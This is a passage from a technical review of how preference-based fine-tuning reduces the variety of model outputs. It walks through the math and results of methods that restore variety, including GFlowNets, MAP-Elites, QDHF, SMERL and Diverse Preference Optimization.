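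### Does the penalty prevent collapse?

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that a penalty for departing from the reference model preserves variety. If the reference model gives every answer some probability, so does the solution, because it multiplies each of those probabilities by an exponential, which is never zero. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues instead that maximising expected reward pushes the model towards collapse, and that the penalty only opposes this pressure and needs careful tuning.

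The two papers define collapse differently. By the first paper's standard, a model that gives B once for every 10⁴³ times it gives A hasn't collapsed. GX-Chen and colleagues instead ask whether every high-reward answer has a high probability, which is a more useful standard for someone who wants several good answers to choose from. Keeping every answer possible isn't an advantage in itself. GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026) point out in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* that a bonus for randomness also leaves some probability on very bad answers. They train on several possible rewards instead.

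### Raters' preference for familiar text

The equal-rewards case assumes that raters judge A and B purely on merit. Zhang, Yu and colleagues argue that people also favour text that is familiar, fluent and predictable, which they call *typicality bias*. They measure familiarity by the probability that a language model gives the text before any training on preferences, and model the learned reward as

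$$R(y)=R_{\text{true}}(y)+\alpha\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)+\text{noise}$$

A positive α means that, of two equally useful answers, the more familiar one gets the higher reward. Substituting this into the solution, without the noise, gives

$$\pi^*(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\;e^{R_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}$$

For two equally useful answers, training raises the ratio of their probabilities under the reference model to the power 1 + α/β. If the reference model gives A nine times as often as B and α equals β, the ratio becomes 9², or 81 to 1. If α is four times β, it becomes 9⁵, or 59,049 to 1. Lowering β doesn't change the ratio when raters are unbiased, but if they have any typicality bias, it makes the rarer answer rarer still.

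To look for the bias, Zhang, Yu and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a set of human ratings. The answers in each pair responded to the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. The more familiar answer tended to get a higher rating for overall helpfulness. The estimated α was 0.57 when the researchers measured familiarity with one language model and 0.65 with another, each with a margin of 0.07.

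This is good evidence that familiar text gets higher ratings, but two equally correct answers may differ in clarity or completeness. If fluent answers are easier to use, part of α reflects real quality. The estimates also use the average log-probability per word fragment, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. A designer therefore can't predict how much variety a model will lose by putting 0.57 in the exponent.

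Errors in the learned reward can have a similar effect even if the raters have no bias. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers to open-ended prompts. Reward models agreed less with the average human rating when comparing answers of similar quality. Some of that drop is unavoidable, because chance differences between raters matter more when the answers differ little. But a reward model still gives each answer a precise score, and with β = 0.05 an accidental gap of 0.1 between scores produces the same 7.4 to 1 ratio as a real one.

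### What happens before training reaches the solution

The solution describes a perfectly trained model, and real training can lose variety that the solution would keep. Suppose a program stores a separate score for each answer and turns the scores into probabilities. The basic policy-gradient method, which reinforces sampled answers according to their reward, changes the score of answer y on average in proportion to

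$$\pi(y)\,\big(R(y)-\bar R\big)$$

where $\bar R$ is the model's current average reward. Take the earlier example, with A at 9%, B at 1% and the rest bad, so that $\bar R$ is 0.1. A's score rises in proportion to 0.09 × 0.9 = 0.081 and B's to 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009. The two answers are equally good, but the program samples A nine times as often and so reinforces it nine times as much. The gap between them widens until nearly every answer is good and $\bar R$ is close to 1. The KL penalty would eventually restore the original ratio, but with a small β this takes a long time, and training may stop first. A real language model doesn't store separate scores, so its path will be messier.

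A forum post, *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, also attributes mode collapse to the update rule. It proposes comparing the reward for an action with the model's own prediction of that reward, so that reinforcement stops once the prediction is right. In its simple example of two actions with rewards of 10 and 100, a program trained this way doesn't collapse onto the action with the larger reward.

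An experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues suggests that these effects matter in practice. They asked a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, to choose randomly between 1 and 2, and gave the same reward for either number if it was in the right format. They repeated the training with different values of β and different random seeds. With the usual KL penalty, all but one of the runs ended with the model giving only one of the numbers. Most of those runs settled on 1, which the model had favoured before training.

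If the objective alone had determined the outcome, every run would have kept the original ratio of 1s to 2s. A strong initial preference could explain why most runs settled on 1, but not why a few settled on 2, because the objective's optimal solution never makes an answer more likely than an equally rewarded one that was initially favoured. Typicality bias can't explain it either, since a program checked the answers instead of a rater. The runs that settled on 2 must therefore be a result of imperfect training.

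### How similar are the answers?

Concern about variety goes back to the first years of chatbots trained this way. GX-Chen and colleagues cite work from 2023 that found answers became better but less diverse. In a larger comparison, *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) tested 20 leading models of the time and found that they produced significantly less variety than human writers. Larger models in a family were often less varied than smaller ones.

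NoveltyBench uses prompts that should produce varied answers, such as a request to roll an imaginary 20-sided die. According to *Thinking Outside the (Gray) Box* (2025), each model answers a prompt ten times, a classifier groups answers that are essentially the same, and the novelty score is the number of groups. *Creative Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that people first labelled 1,100 pairs of answers, so the grouping is based on human judgements of which answers differ.

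Jiang and colleagues used a measure that needs no grouping. They converted each answer into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculated the cosine similarity of every pair, which is 1 for embeddings that point in the same direction. They took 100 open-ended prompts from real chatbot conversations and collected 50 answers to each prompt from each of 25 models. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to a prompt had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models had an average similarity between 0.71 and 0.82, depending on the pair of models. When asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two of the models gave identical mottos.

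These numbers sound high compared with the 0.1 to 0.2 for answers to unrelated prompts, partly because two answers to the same prompt share a topic, a length and a tone even when their ideas differ. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) measured how much these shared features contribute, using answers that Jiang and colleagues had collected from 43 models. They separated the ideas in two ways, by clustering the embeddings and by having another language model label each answer.

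| Pairs of answers | Similarity |
|---|---|
| To unrelated prompts | median about 0.11 |
| To the same prompt, with different ideas | median 0.70 to 0.72 |
| To the same prompt, from different models | average 0.71 to 0.82 |
| To the same prompt, from one model | average above 0.8 in 79% of cases |

The lowest averages for different models are therefore about what one would expect from answers with different ideas. The similarity within one model is harder to explain this way. Between 20% and 32% of the pairs with different ideas scored above 0.8, whereas Jiang and colleagues found that 61% of pairs from the same model did, even with a sampling method intended to increase variety. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the convergence is real but smaller than it first appeared. In their test of 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, answers from one model to a request for a metaphor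 had an average similarity of 0.805.

They also counted the ideas directly. When they asked the 15 models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the 750 answers compared it to a river. Jiang and colleagues had described two clusters, rivers and weavers, but weavers appeared in only 13.6% of the new answers and 3.3% of the older ones. There were many rarer comparisons, including a pickpocket and a glacier, and many of these came from answers that gave several metaphors instead of one. Among answers that gave only one, 85.1% compared time to a river.

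Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, but people also often describe time as a river. Neither group measured how often people would give that answer to the same prompt. Schaeffer and colleagues collected "human" answers in a small pilot but didn't use them because they suspected that language models had written most of them. NoveltyBench's comparison with human writers is therefore valuable, although the models it tested are now well out of date.

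Comparing a model before and after each stage of training shows when variety falls. Zhang, Yu and colleagues did this with Tulu 3, a 70-billion-parameter model whose developers released its intermediate versions. They asked each version to continue poems and scored variety as 100% minus the average similarity. The score fell from 45.4% for the original model to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, and then to 10.8% after direct preference optimisation. Hu and colleagues explain that direct preference optimisation fits the model to preferences through the formula for π\*, without training a separate reward model.

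About 70% of the total drop thus came before Tulu 3 had learned from any preferences, so maximising a reward can't have caused that part. The preference stage then halved the remaining variety, which is consistent with both the objective and typicality bias. Asking for five continuations with their probabilities brought the score back to about 30%, so some variety remained in the model.

### Lost variety or fewer bad answers?

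A model that stops writing nonsense also becomes less varied by most measures. Suppose a model can give ten good answers, each with a probability of 5%, and 50 bad ones, each with 1%. One kind of training removes the bad answers and divides their probability equally among the good ones, so each rises to 10%. Another also removes them but gives one good answer a probability of 91% and leaves 1% for each of the other nine.

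| Model | Effective number of answers | Different good answers in ten tries |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 44.7 | 4.0 |
| Bad answers removed, good ones equally likely | 10 | 6.5 |
| Bad answers removed, one good answer dominant | 1.6 | 1.9 |

The effective number of answers is the exponential of the entropy, $-\sum_y\pi(y)\log\pi(y)$, and equals the number of answers when all are equally likely. It falls sharply in both cases. The average number of different good answers in ten tries rises in the first case and falls in the second, so it can distinguish removing bad answers from losing good ones. Average similarity has the same weakness as the effective number, because removing off-topic answers raises it. Some of the Tulu 3 drop might therefore come from removing off-topic answers, since a model that has never learned to follow instructions can produce them.

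Results from GX-Chen and colleagues show how much the choice of measure matters. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on chat prompts with two standard reinforcement learning methods, GRPO and RLOO, and tested it on prompts that call for creative answers:

| Measure | Before training | GRPO | RLOO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward from a model not used in training | 1.17 | 1.32 | 1.28 |
| Variety of wording | 0.413 | 0.497 | 0.514 |
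| Variety of meaning, from embeddings | 0.220 | 0.193 | 0.192 |
| Distinct kinds of answer | 4.01 | 3.96 | 3.88 |

Variety of meaning, as measured by embeddings, fell by about an eighth, while wording became more varied. The number of distinct kinds of answer hardly changed, and the differences were smaller than the standard error of about 0.25. A researcher who used only embeddings would therefore report a loss of variety that a user who wanted several different answers would barely have noticed. The improvement in reward is consistent with the model having dropped bad answers, but it doesn't prove this, because the table doesn't show how many distinct good answers there were.

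NoveltyBench has a second score that accounts for both variety and quality. It uses a reward model to decide how much credit each new kind of answer gets and gives no credit for repeats, so ten varied but useless answers earn little. The score still depends on the reward model's judgement, which Jiang and colleagues found to be weakest on answers of similar quality.

Questions with a known list of correct answers avoid that problem. Zhang, Yu and colleagues used 40 of them, such as "Name a US state", each with at least 20 correct answers. They collected 100 answers to each question and measured *precision*, the share of answers that were correct, and *coverage*, the share of the correct answers that appeared at least once. Removing bad answers raises precision without lowering coverage. When simply asked for an answer, the models had close to 100% precision but kept repeating a few states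 such as California and Texas. When asked for answers with their probabilities, they covered more of the list with no real loss of precision, so they could produce the missing correct answers but rarely did.

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) finds the same problem with requests to choose evenly among several options. Models trained to follow instructions gave the same option in more than 94% of calls. For some requests, the log-probability of the favoured option was over 14 higher than that of an equally valid alternative, which made it more than a million times as likely.

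## Can variety be added to a single reward?

Language models that keep naming California and Texas can also name the other states, so training could raise the probability of the answers they neglect. Researchers have tried to restore this variety, in robots and molecules as well as text, by adding a rule to a single reward. The rule may give each option a probability that matches its reward, keep the best option of each kind, look for differences only among options that are good enough, or train a model towards good answers that are rare. These rules increase variety, but a single reward contains no information about which differences matter to a user, so the designer has to get that information from somewhere else.

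### Sampling in proportion to reward

A learner that maximises expected reward can end up giving all its probability to the option with the highest reward. In *Flow Network based Generative Models for Non-Iterative Diverse Candidate Generation*, Bengio, Jain and colleagues (2021) instead train a system to produce every option x with a probability proportional to its reward:

$$\pi(x)=\frac{R(x)}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_{x'}R(x')$$

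The system is called a generative flow network, or GFlowNet. All rewards must be positive. If three candidates have rewards of 5, 4 and 1, then Z, the sum of the rewards, is 10, and the system produces the candidates 50%, 40% and 10% of the time. A batch of ten has a 99% chance of containing both high-reward candidates.

No program could list every molecule and add up the rewards. In the main experiment, the system assembles molecules from ready-made blocks, and there are up to 10¹⁶ partial and finished molecules. The system therefore has to learn how much reward lies ahead in each direction. One can picture water flowing through pipes. Z units enter at the start, each building step is a pipe, and R(x) units leave at each finished molecule x. At every point s after the start, the flow in must equal the flow out:

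$$\sum_{\text{steps into }s}F \;=\; R(s)+\sum_{\text{steps out of }s}F$$

R(s) is zero for an unfinished molecule. The system chooses each step with a probability equal to that step's share of the flow.

Suppose the three candidates consist of two blocks each, *aa* (reward 5), *ab* (reward 4) and *bb* (reward 1), and the order of the blocks doesn't matter. These flows satisfy the condition:

| Step | Flow | Probability of taking it |
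|---|---|---|
| start → *a* | 7 | 7/10 |
| start → *b* | 3 | 3/10 |
| *a* → *aa* | 5 | 5/7 |
| *a* → *ab* | 2 | 2/7 |
| *b* → *ab* | 2 | 2/3 |
| *b* → *bb* | 1 | 1/3 |

The system can build *ab* by two routes, and their probabilities add up to 0.7 × 2/7 + 0.3 × 2/3 = 0.4, as intended. A method that gave each route the full reward of 4 would count *ab* twice, producing it 57% of the time and the better candidate, *aa*, only 36%. Bengio and colleagues point out that this bias can grow exponentially with the length of the building process, because there are many more ways to build a large molecule than a small one.

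A neural network learns the flows by predicting the logarithm of the flow through each step. Training reduces the squared difference between the logarithms of the flow in and the flow out. In the molecule experiments, the system took a random step 5% of the time to keep exploring.

The variety is useful when the reward is wrong or incomplete. A drug developer might score molecules with a simulation that stands in for tests on cells, which in turn stand in for clinical trials. If the simulation overrates one family of molecules, a batch drawn entirely from that family may fail completely. If each family has a 30% chance of working, independently of the others, a batch from one family has a 30% chance of containing something useful, while a batch from five families has an 83% chance. The next test can also select for something the reward left out, as the user can when choosing among gaits.

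Bengio and colleagues trained their system, a GFlowNet, on a model's predictions of how strongly a molecule would bind to a particular protein, with most scores between 0 and 10. That model's training data included 300,000 molecules, of which 233 scored above 8. In its best run, the GFlowNet found 2,339 molecules that scored above 8, and only 39 of them were in the data. Its thousand best molecules had an average structural similarity to one another of 0.44, compared with 0.62 for PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method. No laboratory tested these molecules, so the result shows that the system found many different molecules with high predicted scores, but not that they would work as drugs.

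In a second experiment, a slower and more accurate program scored 200 new molecules in each round, and the faster model was retrained on the results. The GFlowNet found better molecules than an older sampling method did. Its best molecules were also less alike, with an average similarity of 0.54 compared with 0.64. Success still meant finding the highest scores, so variety was a means of finding the best molecules, as it is in PB².

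Sampling in proportion to reward can produce mostly mediocre options when they greatly outnumber the excellent ones. If ten molecules each have a reward of 10 and 10,000 each have a reward of 1, the excellent ones account for 100 of the 10,100 units of total reward, so the system produces one of them only about 1% of the time. Near-duplicates cause the same problem, because each of a thousand almost identical molecules gets its own share.

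Raising the reward to a power reduces the problem. With a power of 4, which Bengio and colleagues also tried, the ten excellent molecules would get 91% of the flow. But the power also exaggerates small differences between good options. A molecule with a reward of 10 appears 1.1 times as often as one with a reward of 9 when the reward is unchanged, 1.5 times as often with a power of 4, and 5.4 times as often with a power of 16. With a large enough power, almost all of the flow again goes to the single best option.

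Rewards learned from preferences need a further adjustment, because they contain an arbitrary constant. Sampling in proportion to rewards of 2 and 1 gives odds of 2 to 1, but adding 10 to both rewards changes the odds to 12 to 11. If sampling is instead in proportion to $e^{R}$, the constant has no effect, and two options appear in the same ratio as Bradley-Terry raters would choose them. Sampling in proportion to $e^{R/\beta}$ gives the solution of the usual fine-tuning objective for language models when the reference model gives all options equal probability. A GFlowNet with this target wouldn't inherit a reference model's bias towards certain options, but a small β would still turn slight differences in reward into large differences in probability.

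A trained system can also fail to produce objects in proportion to their rewards. *Pessimistic Backward Policy for GFlowNets*, by Jang, Jang and colleagues (2024), gives a simple example. One object has a reward of 1 and three routes leading to it, while another has a reward of 1/2 and a single route. Only one route to each is used in training. If the system divides the first object's reward equally among its three routes, the one used in training carries only 1/3, less than the 1/2 on the route to the worse object. The system then produces the better object 40% of the time instead of 67%. Training on more of its own samples can't correct the error, because it never takes the other two routes. Jang and colleagues shift as much of each object's reward as possible onto the routes used in training. They report that this improved the discovery of high-reward objects and kept their diversity across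 eight benchmarks.

### Keeping the best of each kind

Mediocre options can't crowd out good ones if each option competes only with others of its own kind. This is the principle of quality diversity. Mouret and Clune (2015) describe its best-known method, MAP-Elites, in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*:

1. The user chooses a measure of performance, such as a robot's speed, and a few features of interest, such as its height and weight.
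2. The program divides each feature into ranges, which together form a grid of cells.
3. It generates random designs, tests them, and puts each into the cell that matches its features. If two designs fall into the same cell, it keeps the better one.
4. It picks an occupied cell at random, makes a slightly altered copy of the design there, tests the copy and places it by the same rule.
5. It repeats the fourth step until time runs out.

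For a walking robot, the features might be step length and noise. A quiet gait with a return of 940 would then replace a quiet gait with the same step length and a return of 930. A loud gait with a return of 950 would not replace either quiet gait, because it belongs in another cell.

The method tries to maximise a sum over the s cells, where $C_i$ is the set of options that belong in cell i and J is performance:

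$$J^*=\sum_{i=1}^{s}\;\max_{x\in C_i}J(x)$$

Dividing this sum by s gives the set value for a user who wants exactly one kind of option, is equally likely to want any kind, and judges options within a kind by J alone. The formula is much less suitable if most users want one of a few kinds. For example, filling an empty cell with a poor gait worth 300 raises the sum as much as improving a popular gait from 600 to 900. A designer who wants to offer only good options must therefore remove the poor ones afterwards.

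Mouret and Clune also claim that MAP-Elites often finds a better top design than methods that search only for the best one, because a design from one cell can lead to a better design in another. They describe their experiments as preliminary and warn that some cells may stay empty, either because the search fails or because no such design can exist.

Vassiliades and Mouret (2018) acknowledge in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation* that the method needs a lot of testing. In a robot-arm experiment by Ding and colleagues, the search tested 100,000 designs to fill about 80% of 2,500 cells. That is practical in a simulator, but at the exoskeleton volunteers' pace of about 100 seconds per gait, the same number of tests would take almost four months of continuous walking. The grid also grows quickly with the number of features. Ten ranges for each of two features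 make 100 cells, but ten ranges for each of the exoskeleton's six gait settings would make a million.

### Learning which differences people notice

A designer can measure a robot's height, but it's much harder to write down what makes two pictures of a bear interestingly different. In Quality Diversity through Human Feedback (QDHF), Ding and colleagues learn the features of the MAP-Elites grid from judgements of similarity. A person sees three options and decides whether the second or the third is more like the first. The program places each option at a point z on a map, which has two dimensions in the experiments. If the person says that option 2 is closer to option 1 than option 3 is, training reduces

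$$\max\big(0,\;m+D(z_1,z_2)-D(z_1,z_3)\big)$$

where D is distance on the map and m is a fixed margin. With m = 1, distances of 0.5 and 2 give a loss of zero, because the map already separates the options clearly enough. Distances of 0.5 and 1 give a loss of 0.5, so training moves option 3 further away or brings option 2 closer.

Judgements about random early attempts don't help much with the better options the search finds later. The program therefore collects judgements in four batches, at the start and after 10%, 25% and 50% of the search. Each time, it adjusts the map and sorts its current options into the new cells.

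Ding and colleagues first tested this on two tasks with a known measure of difference. In one, an arm with ten joints has to reach as many points as possible while keeping its joint angles similar to each other. In the other, a robot has to reach as many parts of a maze as possible. A program answered the similarity questions by comparing positions, with 1,000 answers for the arm and 200 for the maze. The researchers then sorted the results by true position and added up performance over the cells, on a scale from 0 to 100 for the arm:

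| Source of the features | Arm, all options found | Arm, options kept | Maze, all options found | Maze, options kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positions | 74.8 | 74.8 | 42.7 | 42.7 |
| QDHF | 72.5 | 56.4 | 42.0 | 22.5 |
| Judgements collected only at the start | 54.5 | 31.8 | 35.6 | 23.7 |
| Best method without judgements | 53.0 | 18.3 | 40.0 | 22.9 |

Ding and colleagues emphasise that QDHF searches nearly as well as a method given the true positions, which is correct for the columns that count everything the search found. The gap is large for the options the program kept, which are the only ones a user can choose from. If the learned map puts two truly different options into the same cell, the program throws one away. In the maze, the options QDHF kept scored slightly worse than those the simpler methods kept, but covered slightly more of the maze.

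Errors in the judgements make the loss worse. When the researchers reversed 20% of the answers for the arm, the score for all the options found fell from 72.5 to 62.6, and the score for those kept fell from 56.4 to 35.4.

The third experiment used pictures from Stable Diffusion, an image generator. A program measured performance by estimating how well each picture matched its text prompt. The similarity judgements came from DreamSim, a model trained on human judgements of 20,000 sets of three images. For comparison, the researchers generated the same number of pictures at random and kept those that matched the prompt best. Over 100 prompts, QDHF's pictures matched about equally well (68.5 against 67.6) and differed more from each other (an average distance of 0.517 against 0.405).

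Ding and colleagues then showed both sets to online workers, side by side and without saying which method had made them. They collected 50 answers for each prompt:

| Question | QDHF | Random, best matches kept | Couldn't decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which set do you prefer? | 58.4% | 31.9% | 9.7% |
| Which set is more diverse? | 66.7% | 24.8% | 8.6% |
| Which set follows the prompt more accurately? | 52.8% | 40.6% | 6.4% |

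The last row comes from a separate set of prompts that combine two objects, such as a brown car and a red clock. Stable Diffusion often gives both objects the same colour, and a more varied set of pictures is more likely to include a correct one.

This is rare direct evidence that people like a varied set produced this way. But the workers judged whole sets of 16 pictures, and none had to pick a picture and use it. They also answered questions about both preference and diversity for the same two sets, which may have suggested to them that diversity was desirable. Preferences also varied by prompt. For an astronaut riding a horse on Mars, most workers found QDHF's pictures more diverse, but more than half preferred the other set. Users' comments suggested that people sometimes want pictures that focus on the subject.

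QDHF can also learn too little about what looks different. For a prompt about a city centre, it produced day and night scenes but little other obvious variety. Ding and colleagues think DreamSim probably captures differences between cityscapes poorly.

*Diversity from Human Feedback*, by Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), collects slightly more information about each set of three options, namely which two are most alike and which two differ most. It turns the answers into probabilities with the Bradley-Terry model, using similarity in place of reward. In tests on four simulated walking robots, the true difference between two gaits was measured by how much of the time each foot touched the ground. The method ranked all three pairs correctly in 31% to 72% of cases, depending on the robot. QDHF's loss function did so in 31% to 61% of cases, and guessing would do so in about 17%. The comparison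 changed only the loss function, so it doesn't test QDHF's practice of collecting new judgements during the search.

When Wang and colleagues ran MAP-Elites with the true measure, the summed performance was on average about 2.5 times that of even the better map. Their own method also used answers about 25,000 sets of three gaits, which a program supplied. Even at four seconds per set, which is less time than it takes to watch three gaits, a person would need about 28 hours to give those answers.

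### Good enough first, different second

MAP-Elites fills every cell it can, however poor the result. *One Solution is Not All You Need* (Kumar, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) puts quality before variety. Its method, SMERL, requires each policy to come close to the best return and encourages differences only among policies that do. Modelling to generate alternatives, the planners' method, similarly sets a limit on cost and then searches for different plans within it.

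Their example is a walk through a forest. Ordinary training finds the shortest path and forgets the others, so a fallen tree can leave the agent stuck. An agent that remembers several slightly longer paths can switch to one of them. In the ideal version of the problem, the learner looks for a set of policies Π that does as well as possible in the worst of the changed environments M it might face:

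$$\max_{\Pi}\;\min_{M}\;\max_{\pi\in\Pi}R_M(\pi)$$

As in set value, the inner maximum means that only the best member of the set counts each time. SMERL then takes the worst case, whereas set value averages over users.

The learner can't train on environments it has never seen, so SMERL uses a substitute. One neural network serves as several policies, and a code z determines which of them it follows. A second network tries to identify the code from the situations the robot visits. Training then works like this:

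1. The researchers train an ordinary agent and record its best return, $R^*$.
2. At the start of each episode, the program draws a code at random and keeps it for the whole episode.
3. If the return of the episode is within a margin ε of $R^*$, the policy earns a bonus on top of the task's reward. Otherwise it earns the task's reward alone.
4. Both networks update, and the program draws another code.

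The reward at each step is therefore

$$r(s,a)+\alpha\cdot\mathbb{1}\big[R\ge R^*-\varepsilon\big]\cdot\big(\log q(z\mid s)-\log p(z)\big)$$

Here q is the second network's probability for the correct code, p is the chance of drawing that code, and α is the weight of the bonus. With five codes, a robot whose situation reveals nothing about its code gets a bonus of log 0.2 − log 0.2 = 0. If the second network gives the correct code a probability of 0.9, the bonus is about 1.5 before it is multiplied by α.

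PB² has nearly the same switch, but its threshold is a fraction of the best return, so an arbitrary constant in the learned reward can change which policies pass. SMERL's margin is a difference between returns, so the constant cancels when episodes have equal length. If raters compare whole options and the Bradley-Terry model describes their choices well, a margin ε of 0.4 admits an option only if they would choose the best one over it no more than about 60% of the time.

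Kumar and colleagues run each learned policy once in the changed environment and keep the one with the highest return. They tested simulated robots with an obstacle in the way, an added force on a joint, or some failed motors, and report that SMERL handled a variety of such changes better than earlier methods. Their theoretical guarantee covers only changes after which the best policy is one whose return was within ε of the best before the change. For example, if the only remaining path is a long detour, training gave the agent no incentive to learn it.

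The margin keeps bad policies from earning a bonus, but it doesn't ensure that the differences between policies are useful. For example, a robot can make its code easy to identify by holding one knee at a slightly unusual angle. *Controlled Diversity with Preference*, by Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2023), describes this problem in methods that look for distinct behaviour without any reward. In simulated robots, these methods often produce static poses that a network can easily tell apart but that look much the same to a person. With a large α, a policy near the edge of the margin can also rank above the best one.

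Hussonnois and colleagues worry more about dangerous variety, such as a kitchen robot that discovers new things to do with a knife. They use people's preferences to decide where a robot may look for different behaviours. From comparisons of clips, the program learns a reward and rescales it to run from 0 to 1. The preferred region consists of all the situations with a reward above a threshold t:

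$$\hat S=\{s:\hat r(s)\ge t\}$$

The program then divides this region among several behaviours and trains each one to visit its own part. It asks about further clips taken from the new behaviour, and the answers improve the learned reward and the boundary of the region.

In an empty square room with the preferred goal towards one corner, an ordinary method spread its behaviours over the whole room, while this method kept them near that corner. The researchers assumed here that the robot had already seen the whole room and knew the true reward. In other tests, it had to learn the reward from a program's answers. A simulated two-legged runner meant to go backwards learned to do so at several speeds. The speeds varied most when the threshold t was 0.5. A higher threshold left too little room for variety, and a lower one produced behaviours that covered only short distances.

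The threshold applies to individual situations, whereas SMERL's margin applies to the return of a whole episode. A behaviour that ends in the preferred region can still pass through a bad region first, and nothing in the final training stage penalises this. A designer worried about the knife would need a rule that covers the whole movement.

Hussonnois and colleagues look for differences that people would notice by reusing the last hidden layer of the reward network, which they expect to represent whatever affects people's preferences. The runner learned several speeds with these features but nothing relevant with the raw joint measurements. However, if people like a hop and a stride equally, the network can predict their preferences without distinguishing the two, even though a user might want to see both.

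### Training towards unusual answers

A language model's designer can apply the same "good enough, then different" rule when choosing examples for training. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of answers, raising the probability of one and lowering that of the other. Designers often use the highest-scoring answer and the lowest-scoring one. In *Diverse Preference Optimization*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) change only how the program picks the pairs:

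1. The model writes a number of answers to a prompt, and a reward model scores them.
2. The program forms a top group and a bottom group. With a setting of ρ = 25%, the top group contains every answer within a quarter of the total range of scores from the highest, and the bottom group contains every answer equally close to the lowest.
3. It takes the most unusual answer from the top group and the most ordinary one from the bottom group.
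4. The model trains on these pairs in the usual way.

Take five invented answers to a request for a metaphor about time:

| Answer | Score | Probability under the model |
|---|---|---|
| Time is a river | 0.90 | 40% |
| Time is a weaver | 0.85 | 10% |
| Time is a glacier | 0.75 | 1% |
| Time is time | 0.25 | 5% |
| Unreadable text | 0.10 | 0.1% |

The scores span 0.8, so with ρ = 25% the first three answers form the top group and the last two form the bottom group. DPO would train the model towards the river answer and away from the unreadable text, while the new method would train it towards the glacier answer and away from "time is time". With ρ = 0, the two methods choose the same pair.

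Lanchantin and colleagues tried three measures of how unusual an answer is: its probability under the model, how rare its words are among the other answers, and the opinion of a second language model. They started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. When they asked it to invent random people, it called more than a tenth of them Astrid. They then trained it on this task, with every correctly formatted answer earning the same reward, and collected 10,000 answers from each version:

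| Model | Distinct names, cities and jobs, as a share of valid answers | Valid answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.1% | 45.5% |
| DPO | 8.5% | 99.99% |
| Diverse Preference Optimization, by rare words | 54.1% | 99.8% |

The paper's summary describes this as 45.6% more diversity, which is the difference in percentage points between the last two rows. The new method's figure is more than six times DPO's. A separate reward model rated the answers about equally good in all three cases.

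All valid answers are equally good in this task, so training pushed the model away from common valid answers as well as towards rare ones. This is harmless when the model is inventing people, but it would do harm on questions with one right answer, because that answer should be common. Rare bad answers are also less likely to appear as the rejected answer in a pair, as the unreadable text in the example shows. Lanchantin and colleagues prevented a loss of quality in this task by adding pairs of valid and invalid answers.

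In the second task, the model had to list five words that could appear in a story with a given title. With ρ = 30%, the new method used 74.6% more distinct words than DPO, but its quality score was 6.4% lower. Compared with the untrained model, it used 13.6% more distinct words and scored 39.6% higher on quality. Part of the rise in quality may come from following the format more often, because the researchers gave zero to any answer that broke the five-word rule.

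They then had the untrained model write full stories from each version's words, 16 for each title:

| Source of the five words | Distinct words in the stories | Quality score |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 766 | 0.1609 |
| DPO | 708 | 0.1638 |
| New method, ρ = 10% | 737 | 0.1625 |
| New method, ρ = 20% | 784 | 0.1603 |
| New method, ρ = 30% | 814 | 0.1600 |
| New method, ρ = 50% | 921 | 0.1528 |

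The gains here are much smaller. With ρ = 30%, the stories have 15% more distinct words than DPO's and a quality score about 2% lower. None of these settings beats the untrained model on both measures, so the method mostly offers a choice between variety and quality.

The same reward model chose the training pairs and scored the answers for both story tasks, and no people rated the answers. A model that picks the rarest answer above a threshold may also pick answers that the reward model overrates, because unusual answers probably resemble the reward model's training data least.

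More distinct words don't guarantee more distinct ideas, either. For a story called "The Eyes of the World", 16 lists from DPO contained 31 different words, the most common being "witness" and "global". The new method's lists contained 58, including "omniscient", "prophecy" and "visionary". A writer might find these more inspiring, or might think all three suggest the same story about a seer.

### Who decides what counts as different?

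Each of these methods depends on a measure of difference that the reward can't supply. In MAP-Elites, the user chooses the features openly. In a GFlowNet the choice is less visible, because the system treats any two distinct molecules as separate options, however similar they are. SMERL counts any difference that a network can detect in the robot's situations, and Lanchantin and colleagues let the designer choose among probability, rare words and another model's assessment. The choice strongly affected their results. Compared with the untrained model, the five-word lists gained 35% in distinct words when the program selected by probability, 16% by rare words, and 2% by the other model's assessment.

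Learning the measure of difference from people removes the need to write it down, which helps with pictures and gaits. In the image study, two-thirds of the answers named QDHF's sets as the more diverse, which suggests that the learned measure can match what people see. The robot tests are weaker evidence because a program answered the questions, using a true measure of difference that the learner never saw. B-Pref uses the same design with a hidden reward. The robot tests therefore can't show whether real people would agree on a measure. Wang and colleagues leave differences between people's views to future work.

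People can also judge only what the designer shows them. Someone comparing silent clips of two gaits will call them similar if the legs move the same way, even if one gait is twice as loud.

Options that look different may still suit the same people. A and B suited the same type of user in the earlier example, but they might look nothing alike, while C might look almost the same as A. Similarity judgements would then favour offering A and B, which are together worth 6.8, over A and C, which are worth 9.6. To find the better pair, a designer has to ask people which option they would take, and allow for different people taking different ones.

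## What changes if the learner keeps several possible rewards?

When users disagree, a learner can still fit one reward to all their comparisons, but that reward doesn't record which users wanted what. If the learner instead keeps several possible reward functions, each with a probability, it can ask the current user a few questions to work out which reward is theirs, then serve the best option under it. Or it can offer a set with a good option for each likely reward.

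### What one reward does to mixed preferences

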